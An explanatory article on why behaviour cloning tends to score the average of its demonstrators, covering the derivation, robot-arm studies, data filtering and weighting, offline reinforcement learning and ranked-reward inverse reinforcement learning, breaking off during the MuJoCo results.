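# The performance ceiling of behaviour cloning on imperfect demonstrations

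## What behaviour cloning is and why a copy scores the average of its data

Behaviour cloning trains a machine to do a task by having it copy recordings of someone else doing the task. It is the simplest kind of imitation learning, in which a machine learns from examples of behaviour rather than from a score. Engineers use it to train robot arms, driving systems and game-playing programs, and AI companies use it under a different name when they turn a raw language model into an assistant. The method is popular because showing a skill is often much easier than specifying it. Nearly everyone can pick up a wet cup while a machine records the movement, but few people could write down how hard to grip it. The drawback is that the method can't distinguish the good parts of a recording from the mistakes.

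People usually say that a clone can be no better than its demonstrator. This rule is clear when there is one demonstrator, but with a hundred, some skilled and some careless, it is not obvious whose level the rule refers to. The question is important for language models, because their developers pay people to write example answers and then train the models on them. If a model can only match those writers, further progress has to come from another source.

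Early work on behavioural cloning kept each person's data separate. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes a 1992 experiment in which three people each flew the same plan thirty times on a flight simulator, taking off, making two turns and landing. The simulator logged about 90,000 events, pairing each control action with the state of the aircraft a little earlier, because a pilot takes a second or more to react. A program then built decision trees that predicted what the pilot would do with each control, given readings such as altitude, airspeed and heading. These trees then flew the simulated plane. The researchers built a separate autopilot for each pilot because people fly the same plan in different ways. For example, a pilot can hold altitude with the throttle or by pitching the nose up and down.

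Each recorded flight is a demonstration. The trained trees are a policy, which is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. A decision tree of this sort puts all the probability on one action, while a neural network, the usual choice today, spreads it out. A reward is a number for how well things went, so a smooth landing should get a higher reward than a bumpy one. Rewards are used to judge a clone after training, but not to train it.

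### The cloning loss

Training adjusts the policy so as to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. For a policy $\pi$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and a dataset $D$ of situations $s$ paired with the demonstrator's actions $a$, the quantity to minimise is

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right],$$

the average negative log-probability of the demonstrated action. If the policy gave that action a probability of 0.9, the example costs 0.11. At 0.5 it costs 0.69, and at 0.01 it costs 4.6. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, set this loss beside the objective of reinforcement learning, which is to maximise the expected sum of rewards. The second formula has a reward term in it and the first has none. A demonstrator's worst moment enters the cloning loss on the same terms as the finest.

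Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of a language model is this procedure applied to text. The model has already learned to continue text from a huge mass of documents, and SFT trains it further on prompts paired with responses worth imitating. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives the translation. The situation is the prompt plus whatever the response contains so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the environment does nothing except append the token to the text. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ the loss is

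$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which is how *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) writes it, averaged over the dataset. Only the details differ from the flight simulator. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), for example, reports that computing the loss on the response alone, and leaving out the prompt, improved performance significantly. Some language-model work drops the separate name altogether: *Agentic Proposing* (2026), which trains a model on transcripts from a teacher model, calls the step "behavioral cloning".

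### Why the clone earns the average

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the cleanest version of the argument for a ceiling. In its setup, $k$ experts all face the same inputs. For each input, one expert, picked uniformly at random, supplies the answer that goes into the data. The learner has unlimited data and can represent any policy.

Take a single input $x$, and write $f_i(y \mid x)$ for the probability that expert $i$ gives the answer $y$. The answers in the data then follow the mixture

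$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x),$$

and the expected loss of a model $f$ on this input splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y \bar f(y \mid x)\log f(y \mid x) = H(\bar f) + D_{KL}(\bar f \,\|\, f).$$

The first part, the entropy of the mixture, measures how much the experts' answers vary, and the learner cannot change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between the mixture and the model. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model equals the mixture. Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025) also note, in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, that for robots minimising the cloning loss amounts to minimising the divergence from the human's policy.

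Suppose seven in ten demonstrators turn left at a junction and the other three turn right. A model that gives left a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61, while one that gives it 0.9 has an average loss of 0.76. The second model scores worse even if left is the correct turn.

Now bring in the reward. If the answer $y$ earns $r(x,y)$, a policy's expected reward on $x$ is $\sum_y f(y \mid x)\,r(x,y)$, a sum in which the probabilities serve as weights. Put the mixture in place of $f$ and the sum comes apart into the experts' own expected rewards, added together and divided by $k$. Averaging over all the inputs gives

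$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i).$$

Because the clone's score is the average of the experts' scores, at least one expert must do as well as the clone or better, whatever the experts are like. Zhang and colleagues state this as Proposition 1. Their proof establishes the stronger result that the clone scores exactly the average, which may be far below the best expert's score.

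The derivation treats a response as one choice, whereas a language model writes token by token and a robot moves step by step. For text, the result still holds. Suppose two people write directions to the station, one along the river and the other over the bridge. Once a response has started along the river, every matching example in the data comes from the first person, so the clone continues as that person did. It therefore produces whole responses in the same proportions as the writers did. In robotics, actions also affect which situations come up next, and the expected reward is not linear in the policy. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023), a paper on multi-agent learning, explains in an appendix that the reward is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state. An average of these frequencies always corresponds to some single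 policy. A perfect clone of the pooled data is that policy, so it also scores the average.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the prediction on GPT-2, a small language model. They made up a world of fictional entities, gave each simulated expert true beliefs about a fixed share of the facts and false beliefs about the rest, and fine-tuned the model on what the experts wrote. When the model sampled from its learned probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' share of true beliefs, which agrees with the derivation. But all the experts in this test were equally good, so the result cannot show whether the model matched the average expert or the best one.

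### Three writers and three limits

Suppose three people each write a third of the responses in an SFT dataset, and a panel marks the responses out of ten. Writer A averages 9, writer B 6 and writer C 3. The clone averages 6, the same as the dataset, because it writes like A on a third of its attempts, like B on a third and like C on a third, and the user can't choose which.

The average depends on each writer's share of the data. If C had written half of the responses and A and B a quarter each, the clone's score would drop to 5.25. Without C, and with A and B contributing equally, it would rise to 7.5. With only A's responses, it would reach 9.

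Splitting the marks by topic brings out a further distinction.

| Topic | Writer A | Writer B | Writer C | Clone of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 10 | 6 | 0 | 5.3 |
| Travel | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Tax | 7 | 7 | 9 | 7.7 |
| Average | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6.0 |

C is very bad at cooking and travel but the best of the three on tax. A dataset made of A's cooking and travel responses and C's tax responses would average 9.7, and a clone trained on it would outscore every contributor. "The demonstrator ceiling" might therefore mean any of three levels: the average demonstrator at 6, the best demonstrator at 9, or the best behaviour found anywhere in the data at 9.7. The third could be even higher if one writer's opening fits well with another's ending.

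Published statements of the ceiling often don't distinguish these levels. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on training language models, states that a model trained to imitate a demonstrator can at best become as good as that demonstrator. Pearce and Zhu (2021) write much the same about a game-playing agent in *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*. Both statements refer to a single demonstrator. The report on Meta's Llama 2 models sets the cap at the level of its most skilled annotators, but an exact copy of a mixed dataset only reaches that dataset's average.

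### Where information about quality comes from

Getting from 6 to 7.5 or 9 requires knowing who wrote well. The loss does not contain that information, so someone has to supply it, usually before training starts. Pearce and Zhu used the scoreboard in a shooting game. They recorded 95 hours of play on public servers, following whichever player was doing best at the time, and trained a network on the recordings. Then they fine-tuned it on about three hours of play by one strong player, from the top 10 per cent. Fine-tuning moved the policy towards a better demonstrator while keeping the variety learned in the first stage, which three hours of play could not have provided. The agent ended up at roughly the level of a casual human player, some way below the strong player.

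Most writing has no built-in score, so someone or something has to judge the outputs. A preference comparison is a judgement that one of two outputs is better. A verifier is anything that checks or scores an output, such as an answer key, a set of unit tests or a model trained for the purpose. In *Agentic Proposing*, where the model learns to invent problems, a yes-or-no verifier discards every transcript that ends in an inconsistent or unsolvable problem. The model then trains on the remaining transcripts with the cloning loss.

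This suggests an objection to the rule itself. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) raises it, pointing out that the supervised loss has the same form wherever the data came from. A developer can apply it to answers that people wrote, that a search procedure found, or that passed a reward filter, and these contain different information. The objection seems correct. It implies that the ceiling is a property of the dataset, and that a comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning proves little unless both had access to equally good candidates. But the paper also acknowledges that ordinary SFT has no direct way to discover a behaviour that is missing from the demonstrations and never exposed by the process that generates the data.

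There is also a way to estimate quality with no scores and no judge. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use only the knowledge of who gave which demonstration. When there is a fixed set of possible actions, they assume that a demonstrator with expertise $\rho$ in some state behaves like the ideal policy $\pi^*$ with weight $\rho$ and otherwise picks among the actions $\mathcal{A}$ at random:

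$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho}{|\mathcal{A}|}.$$

Their method fits the policy and each demonstrator's expertise together, so it can learn to give less weight to demonstrators whose actions look scattered. Ordinary cloning is the special case in which every demonstrator's expertise is 1. In tests on grid worlds, robot control and chess endgames, the method did better than competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7 per cent on average, and the learned policy could outperform the best demonstrator.

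The assumption that bad play is random takes the place of labels as the source of information about quality, but it does not fit demonstrators with a consistent bad habit. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and allows bad behaviour to have its own pattern. It treats each demonstrator's data as a blend of one good and one bad behaviour in unknown proportions, and separates them by learning to predict which demonstrator each action came from. The method still needs at least one query to an expert to identify the good behaviour, because the demonstrations do not contain that single bit of information.

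### What the derivation assumes

The result that a clone scores the average of its data depends on four assumptions: the demonstrators all face the same inputs, the model fits the data exactly, it samples at temperature 1, and it has no information beyond what the demonstrations contain. Real systems violate all four to some degree.

Shared inputs fail whenever people choose what to write about. Take the table above, leave out B, and let A answer only the cooking and travel prompts and C only the tax prompts. A plain clone now averages 9.7 with no filtering by anyone, because the writers have sorted themselves. Abreu and colleagues prove what this requires in the case of two experts $a$ and $b$. The clone can beat both only if

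$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x)-g(b \mid x))\big] > 0,$$

where $r_x$ is an expert's expected reward on the input $x$ and $g(a \mid x)$ is the chance that an example with that input came from expert $a$. In words, each expert has to turn up more often, on the whole, where that expert is the better of the two. The condition is necessary and not sufficient. It is a plausible one for text from the internet, where lawyers comment on law more than cooks do. It is less plausible for hired writers who answer whatever prompts they receive.

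A clone that doesn't fit its demonstrations exactly can score above or below their average, but it usually scores below. Pearce and Zhu note that a clone may do worse than its demonstrator because it is only an approximation, and over a long sequence small errors can build up as they lead to situations that no demonstration covers. Which behaviours suffer most depends on how common they are. Parekh and colleagues divide a dataset into distinct behaviours, each making up a share $\rho_i$ of the examples, and show that the cloning loss is the sum of the mismatches on each behaviour, weighted by those shares. A network with enough capacity and data could bring every term to zero. A network without them reduces this loss most by getting the common behaviours right, so a robot that has seen many drawers opened and few sliders moved may learn to open the drawer but fail to move the slider, however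 much the slider matters.

Fitting the demonstrations poorly sometimes helps. Bain and Sammut found that their autopilots flew more smoothly than one would expect from the logs. The pilots had made many spurious movements, through inattention and the corrections that followed, which an exact copy would have reproduced. The tree-building program pruned away branches that explained only this noise, which the researchers called a "clean-up effect".

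Temperature controls how a model samples. At temperature 1, the model draws each option with the probability it has learned. As the temperature falls towards 0, the model picks the most probable option more and more often, and at 0 it always does, which is called greedy sampling. The derivation holds at temperature 1, but at lower temperatures the clone no longer behaves like the mixture of demonstrators. If the demonstrators make different mistakes, it can then outperform all of them, as Zhang and colleagues found in chess.

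Language models break the last assumption most plainly. A pretrained model has read far more than the people who wrote its SFT responses, and those responses may only steer what it already knows. Even without such knowledge, a model can combine facts that no single demonstrator knew together. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on experts who each knew one cluster of facts in the fictional world, then asked it questions that no expert could have answered, because each required one fact from each of two clusters. The model got 34 per cent right, against 20 per cent for a baseline that guesses from simple co-occurrence, and over 60 per cent when it could write out the intermediate step.

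## Robot arms taught by operators of unequal skill

The direct way to test the averaging result is to have people of different skill record the same task, then train one clone on each group's recordings and another on the mixture. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) did this in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, a study known as robomimic, after its software. The operators, some of them thousands of miles away, steered simulated robot arms with smartphones while watching video in a browser. The five tasks were lifting a cube (Lift), moving a can into a bin (Can), fitting a square nut over a rod (Square), passing a hammer between two arms (Transport), and assembling a frame and hanging a wrench on it (Tool Hang).

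The mixed-skill data covered every task but the last. Six operators each recorded 50 demonstrations per task, working in pairs on Transport. Two were experienced (labelled "better"), two adequate ("okay") and two inexperienced ("worse"). The less skilled groups took longer. On Square, the average demonstration lasted 185 time steps for the better pair, 265 for the okay pair and 357 for the worse pair.

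The table gives the clones' success rates in per cent. The plain clone picks each action from the current observation alone, while the clone with memory is a recurrent network that also uses information from recent steps.

| Demonstrators | Demonstrations | Can, plain | Can, memory | Square, plain | Square, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 100 | 56.7 | 92.0 | 22.0 | 39.3 |
| Okay | 100 | 72.0 | 95.3 | 27.3 | 45.3 |
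| Better | 100 | 83.3 | 99.3 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| Worse and okay | 200 | 74.7 | 98.7 | 28.7 | 55.3 |
| Worse and better | 200 | 76.0 | 100.0 | 46.7 | 73.3 |
| Okay and better | 200 | 90.7 | 100.0 | 56.7 | 74.0 |
| One proficient operator | 200 | 95.3 | 100.0 | 78.7 | 84.0 |

The plain clone performs roughly as the derivation predicts. Adding the worst operators' 100 demonstrations to the best operators' 100 lowered its score by 7 points on Can and 12 on Square. The resulting scores lie between those of clones trained on each group alone, a little above the midpoint.

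The clone with memory is a partial exception. Adding the same poor demonstrations to the best group's raised its success on Square from 66.0 to 73.3 per cent. But this also doubled the number of demonstrations, and Mandlekar and colleagues found that more data helped a great deal on the harder tasks. The last row is a better comparison because it also uses 200 demonstrations. There the proficient operator's data gave 84.0 per cent, so adding poor demonstrations helped, but less than adding good ones.

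Memory probably helps because operators differ in style as well as in skill. A clone without it can begin a movement as one person would and continue it as another. A network that predicts a single action has a related problem. Under the usual squared-error loss, its best prediction is the average of the recorded actions, so if one operator goes round an obstacle on the left and another on the right, the average runs into the obstacle. Mandlekar and colleagues normally had the network output a mixture of several possible actions. When they made it predict just one, success on the mixed-skill Transport data fell by 58 per cent in relative terms. Disagreement between demonstrators can therefore make a clone perform worse than they do on average, even if each of them is competent.

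In another dataset, an experienced operator recorded two demonstrations of the Can task from each of 100 starting positions, placing the can correctly in one and throwing it out of reach in the other. An exact copy of these demonstrations should therefore succeed half the time. Both clones did better, with the plain clone succeeding 64 per cent of the time and the clone with memory 70 per cent.

The scoring method may explain most of this apparent small advantage over the average demonstrator. The researchers tested each policy about forty times during training, on 50 trials each time, and reported the best result. A policy that truly succeeded half the time would score about 65 per cent on the best of forty such tests by luck. The same practice inflates the results in the table above. When Mandlekar and colleagues instead chose a version by its loss on held-out data, or took the last one,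 success was 10 to 100 per cent lower in relative terms, so even knowing when to stop training required a measure of quality.

Failed attempts can still be useful for training. Song, Mittal and Jain (2026), in *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, chose three tasks that skilled operators almost never complete by remote control, such as carrying a plate of loose tomatoes. A coding agent wrote limits on the arm's movement, such as how far the plate could tilt, and revised them after each session. With these limits active, the operators' success rate rose from at most 10 per cent to between 70 and 90 per cent. Policies trained on both successes and failures did better than those trained on successes alone, and succeeded 60 to 70 per cent of the time with the limits still active. However, as in robomimic, the mixed dataset was also larger. The policies also succeeded less often than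 the assisted operators who had produced the data.

### Joining the good parts of flawed attempts

Offline reinforcement learning also learns from a fixed set of recordings, but the recordings include rewards. In principle it can outperform every demonstrator by combining the opening of one attempt with the ending of another.

Suppose two operators each fit the nut over the rod once, and both recordings pass through the same position, with the nut held level above the rod. Operator A reaches that position in 40 steps, then fumbles for 160, for a total of 200. Operator B drops the nut twice and takes 140 steps to reach it, but finishes in another 30, for a total of 170. A clone trained on both recordings would average 185 steps, and a clone trained only on the faster one would take 170. Combining A's approach with B's finish would take 70.

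A value-based method finds this route by working backwards. Give every step a reward of −1, and let the value of an action be its own reward plus the value of the best action that the data offers next:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

At the crossing point, B's continuation is worth −30 and A's is worth −160, so the maximum is −30. Adding this to the value of each opening gives −40 − 30 = −70 for A's and −140 − 30 = −170 for B's. The method therefore picks A's opening followed by B's finish, although nobody demonstrated the whole sequence.

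Mandlekar and colleagues tried two such methods. Batch-Constrained Q-Learning takes the maximum only over actions that resemble those in the data, and Conservative Q-Learning lowers the estimated value of actions outside the data. With recordings from partly trained reinforcement-learning agents, Batch-Constrained Q-Learning lifted the cube 91.3 per cent of the time, against 65.3 for the plain clone. Both methods did badly on human recordings. On Square, with data from the worse and better operators, Batch-Constrained Q-Learning succeeded 15.3 per cent of the time and Conservative Q-Learning 1.3, against 46.7 for the plain clone. They also did badly on the paired good and bad demonstrations, scoring 44.7 and 6.0 per cent, although the rewards marked which attempts had succeeded.

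The study does not establish why. One likely reason is that people act on more than the current observation, including what they did a moment ago, whereas the backward calculation treats two operators at the same recorded position as interchangeable. A hybrid called IRIS, which combines value estimates with memory, scored 75.3 per cent on the paired data, the best of the six methods in the study. This is still far below what the rewards should have made possible, since a clone with memory scores close to 100 per cent on the Can task when trained on 100 good demonstrations.

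### Choosing which demonstrations to copy

A simpler fix keeps the cloning loss but changes how much each example counts. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) express this by multiplying each example's term in the loss by a weight. Ordinary cloning is the case where every weight is 1, and filtering is the case where each weight is either 0 or 1. The methods differ mainly in how they set the weights.

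Discriminator-weighted behaviour cloning weights its training data using a small set of demonstrations already known to be expert. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell expert data from the rest, and uses that network's scores as the weights. The method can fail if the discriminator mistakes an unusual but good action for a bad one. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, compared it on eight simulated control tasks with a plain clone trained on the expert set alone. The weighted clone did better on only three. On pushing two blocks into two targets, which has several valid solutions, it scored 26.0 per cent, against 34.4 per cent for the plain clone.

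*Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) presents Demo-SCORE, a method that uses the robot's own trial runs to filter demonstrations. The demonstrations all succeeded, so nothing in the recordings marks any of them as bad. The researchers first train a policy on all of them and run it at several stages of training, and each run is labelled a success or a failure. They then train small classifiers to predict the outcome from the robot's state, one on the runs from each earlier stage. To guard against overfitting, they keep the classifier that predicts best on runs from the last stage. Finally, they discard the demonstrations to which it gives a low average chance of success and train again on the rest.

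Filtering the demonstrations raised success on the square-nut task from 79.9 to 94.4 per cent, averaged over six mixtures of human and scripted demonstrations. Adding the robot's successful runs to the training data, without removing any demonstrations, gave 88.2 per cent. On four tasks with real arms, filtering raised success by an average of almost 30 percentage points, over 30 trials each. On a fifth, longer task, filling a cup with jellybeans, the original clone never finished, while the clone trained on filtered demonstrations finished 20 per cent of the time. The method needed few trial runs, and with ten from each of the earlier stages it still reached 92.0 per cent on the square nut.

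The classifier removed demonstrations in which operators picked up a strawberry from above rather than from the side. Both approaches worked for the operators, but the robot often failed when it copied the one from above. The quality of a demonstration thus depends on the learner, and a person who watched only the recordings might have kept demonstrations that the robot could not copy reliably.

Demo-SCORE recovers part of the success rate that the clone lost in copying its demonstrators, but it does not exceed theirs, since they succeeded every time. The method needs an initial policy that succeeds at least occasionally. In simulation, Chen and colleagues built the datasets from a few distinct strategies, which are easier to separate than the gradual differences between real operators.

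Yang and colleagues' own method replaces the single weight with a short written label for each recorded action. A program writes the label, which states how far the task has progressed, whether the action is good, and how the movement should change. A small language model learns to predict these labels from the robot's state and action, using both good and bad demonstrations. The policy then trains on the expert demonstrations with the cloning loss plus a penalty, which applies when the language model assigns the expert's label a lower probability for the policy's action than for the expert's. Because the language model is differentiable, the penalty also provides a direction for adjusting the movement.

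This raised a plain clone from 54.8 to 80.4 per cent on putting a lid on a box and from 34.4 to 47.2 per cent on the two-block task. It hardly helped on inserting a peg into a tight hole, where the result rose from 66.4 to 67.2 per cent. A harder test on the lid task had no separate expert set, and the researchers selected training data using the labels themselves. When only a third of the selected examples came from real experts, the plain clone scored 50.0 per cent, the discriminator-weighted clone 34.7 and the language-critique clone 71.3. The language-critique clone's advantage shrank with cleaner data and reversed on a sweeping task.

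The labels arguably contain most of the solution, because the program that writes them uses features its designers chose for each task, such as the distance to an object or whether the gripper is closed. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the labels, success on the lid task fell to 55.6 per cent, about the level of plain cloning. Labels from o4-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model, did no better with the same small language model, and they agreed with the program on how to correct the movement only 18.8 per cent of the time. Replacing the sentences with plain categories gave 82.0 per cent, slightly more than with sentences. On this task, at least, the gain came from accurate information about each action, and the wording mattered little.

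The same experiments suggest that offline reinforcement learning has improved since robomimic. Yang and colleagues converted their labels into rewards and trained several such methods with them. Conservative Q-Learning again did badly, but a newer method based on diffusion models, which build an action by gradually removing noise, beat a diffusion policy cloned from the expert data on five of the eight tasks.

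### Leaving room for improvement

A cloned policy may also serve as the starting point for reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries the task and learns from the outcome. Its value then depends on the range of actions it tries as well as its success rate, because reinforcement learning can reinforce only actions that the policy sometimes takes. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary cloning can rule out actions needed for further improvement.

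Take a situation with four possible actions, which the demonstrator met four times and handled the same way each time. A clone that fits the data exactly gives that action a probability of 1 and the other three 0. Four observations are weak evidence that the demonstrator never does anything else, but the clone will never try the alternatives, however long it practises. Wagenmaker and colleagues average over all the demonstrators who could have produced the data. If the demonstrator took action $a$ on $T(s,a)$ of $T(s)$ visits to situation $s$, and there are $A$ possible actions, this gives

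$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{T(s,a)+1}{T(s)+A}.$$

The familiar action now has a probability of 0.625, and each of the others has 0.125. After 400 identical observations, each of the others would have a probability of 0.0025. The policy therefore varies its actions where there is little data and closely copies the demonstrations where there is a lot. Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere would disrupt the movements that the demonstrations had clearly established.

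Robot movements are continuous, so the practical version estimates uncertainty by training several predictors on resampled data and measuring how much their predictions differ. It then adds noise of that size to the recorded actions and trains the policy on them in the usual way. This is not meant to raise the clone's own score. Wagenmaker and colleagues cite a theorem that, without rewards, no method can do much better than plain cloning across all possible tasks.

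Two policies that succeed about equally often as clones can clearly differ in how much they gain from practice. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, the standard clone succeeded 22.2 per cent of the time and the posterior clone 23.5. The researchers then collected 2,000 trial runs with each, trained a value function on the outcomes, and used it to choose the best of several sampled actions at every step. The standard clone rose to 36.3 per cent and the posterior clone to 63.4. With uniform noise the figure was 47.6. On a real arm, after 100 trial runs, the standard clone went from 2 successes in 20 to 10 at picking up a banana, and the posterior clone from 4 to 16. Twenty trials is a small sample, and on robomimic's Square task the difference between the two after practice was within the margin of error.

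### Robots that practise

Speed is the most obvious limit that operators pass on to a robot. A policy trained on slow recordings moves slowly, even if the hardware could go faster. One remedy is to edit the recordings. *VOLT* (2026) reports that speeding up every action causes failures where the movement has to be precise, so the method accelerates only the segments that can tolerate it. *RePace* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to choose how much to speed up each part of a demonstration.

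*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The company first trains the model on demonstrations. The robot then practises the task while people label each attempt a success or a failure and sometimes take over to correct a mistake.

A second network learns from all these attempts to predict how many steps remain before the task is complete, with a large penalty for failure. An action has a positive advantage if the attempt went better after it than this network had predicted. Each action in the data then gets a text tag, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", and the policy trains on all the data with an ordinary imitation loss. When the policy runs on the robot, it always receives the positive tag. It is still copying, but it has learned which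 behaviour goes with each tag, so the positive tag lets it produce the better kind.

After practice, the model's successful completions per hour more than doubled on making espresso and folding varied laundry, and its failure rate fell by about half. With no human corrections, two rounds of 300 attempts raised throughput on T-shirts and shorts by 50 per cent. The researchers also tried to stop the robot folding shirts with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

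These comparisons are with earlier versions of the policy, so they show that the robot improved on its cloned policy, but not whether it became faster than the operators. People still had to label the attempts and reset the scene.

Amin and colleagues found that tagging worked better than weighting on the same data, while Chen and colleagues had found that tagging demonstrations by success or failure worked less well than removing demonstrations. The results are compatible because the tags differed. Every demonstration in Chen and colleagues' test had succeeded, so the unreliable strategies carried the same favourable tag as the reliable ones. The tags in π\*0.6 apply to single actions and come from a learned estimate of progress, so they can mark a poor movement within a successful attempt.

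Later work has cut the amount of practice needed. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes a system that adds a small network to adjust the actions of a large pretrained one. Average success rose from 42 to 97 per cent with at most ten minutes of data from the robot's own attempts and no human intervention during training.

In November 2026, Korniak and colleagues asked whether practice on some tasks improves a robot on others. They compared fine-tuning on the robot's successful attempts (filtered cloning) with methods that also train a critic, a network that estimates how well each action will turn out. When the practice tasks were varied enough, all the methods improved performance on new tasks to some degree, but those with a critic improved it substantially more. Using the critic to retrain the policy worked better than using it only to choose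 among the policy's proposed actions. A critic can score actions on tasks the robot has never practised, whereas filtering only selects past attempts for the policy to imitate.

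## Video games and simulated walkers learned from ranked poor attempts

Practice improved the robots in the last section because people labelled their attempts or a simulator scored them. Without such feedback, a learner can try to infer the demonstrator's goal from the demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by inferring a reward function, which can then be used to train a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning. If the inferred reward captures the goal but not the clumsy execution, the policy could outperform every demonstrator.

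The usual way of choosing the reward prevents this. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that most methods look for a reward under which the demonstrations are near-optimal. If a driver always brakes too early, such a reward has to score early braking highly, and a policy trained on it will brake early too.

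An early method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng makes the ceiling exact. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from other cars, with unknown weights $w$. Let $\mu(\pi)$ list how much of each feature a policy $\pi$ collects on average, counting later steps for less. The policy's value is then $V(\pi) = w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. The method finds a policy $\psi$ whose feature totals match those of the expert's policy $\pi_E$, and a close enough match guarantees that

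$$|V(\psi) - V(\pi_E)| \le \varepsilon.$$

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, observe that this bound keeps the apprentice's performance close to the expert's, even when the expert performs badly.

They removed the upper limit by assuming one more piece of knowledge, namely whether each feature is good or bad. After flipping the sign of the bad features, every weight is zero or more, and the weights can be scaled to add up to 1. Their algorithm looks for the policy with the largest advantage over the expert under the least favourable weights:

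$$v^* = \max_\psi \min_w \big[w\cdot\mu(\psi) - w\cdot\mu(\pi_E)\big], \qquad V(\psi) \ge V(\pi_E) + v^* - \varepsilon.$$

Suppose the expert driver averages 5 for safety and 3 for speed, and another policy averages 6 and 4. The second policy is better by 1 whatever the weights, so $v^*$ is at least 1. If no policy can gain on one feature without losing on the other, $v^*$ is 0, and the guarantee is only that the apprentice will do at least about as well as the expert. The guarantee also requires that the learner can repeatedly compute near-optimal policies for trial rewards, that the listed features come close to expressing the true reward, and that their signs are right. Few people could write such a list for the pixels of a video game.

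### Learning a reward from a ranking

Brown and colleagues replaced the list with a ranking of the attempts from worst to best. Their method, T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation), trains a neural network to give each state a reward $\hat r(s)$ so that better attempts have higher totals. The reward has to match the ranking, but it need not make any attempt look optimal. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes all behaviour optimal but can't match the ranking, because it gives every attempt the same total.

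Write $\hat R(\tau)$ for the sum of the predicted rewards along an attempt $\tau$. The probability that attempt B is better than attempt A depends only on the difference between their sums:

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{\hat R(B)}}{e^{\hat R(A)}+e^{\hat R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(B)-\hat R(A))}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. The loss for a pair is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the model's probability that the higher-ranked attempt is better, and training minimises the sum over all pairs. Reward models for language models use the same loss on human comparisons of text.

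Suppose a simulated walker makes two attempts, each three states long. In attempt A, it stands, leans and falls. In attempt B, which is ranked higher, it stands and then takes two steps.

| State | Reward before training | Reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Leaning | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Fallen | 0.2 | −0.9 |
| Stepping | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Total for A | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Total for B | 0.7 | 1.3 |

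Before training, the totals differ by 0.1, so B's probability is 0.52 and the loss is 0.64. After training, they differ by 2.1, so the probability is 0.89 and the loss is 0.12. Standing occurs once in each attempt and cancels out, so this pair provides no information about it. Three steps in a row would now total 1.8, more than either recorded attempt, although nobody demonstrated them. The reward can therefore rank behaviour above the best demonstration, provided that the differences between poor and mediocre attempts also distinguish mediocre attempts from good ones.

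A dozen attempts give only 66 pairs, so T-REX trains on thousands of pairs of short excerpts. Each excerpt takes the rank of its attempt, which is sometimes wrong because a bad attempt can contain a good stretch. For most of the Atari games, Brown and colleagues also required the excerpt from the better attempt to start no earlier than the one from the worse attempt. This adds a small piece of prior knowledge about games by favouring rewards that rise as the game goes on.

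During reinforcement learning, a new policy plays in the simulator. After each step, the network scores the state, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more predicted reward over time. The policy never receives the true score. Unlike a clone, the policy needs a simulator or a real environment in which to make a great many attempts, totalling 50 million frames for each Atari game.

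### Results on walkers and Atari games

The first tests used three bodies in the MuJoCo physics simulator, each of which had to move forward as fast as possible. Brown and colleagues generated the demonstrations with an agent instead of people. They trained the agent on the true reward, saved it at intervals, and recorded one attempt from each saved version. They then kept only the worst 9 to 40 attempts and ranked them by true score.

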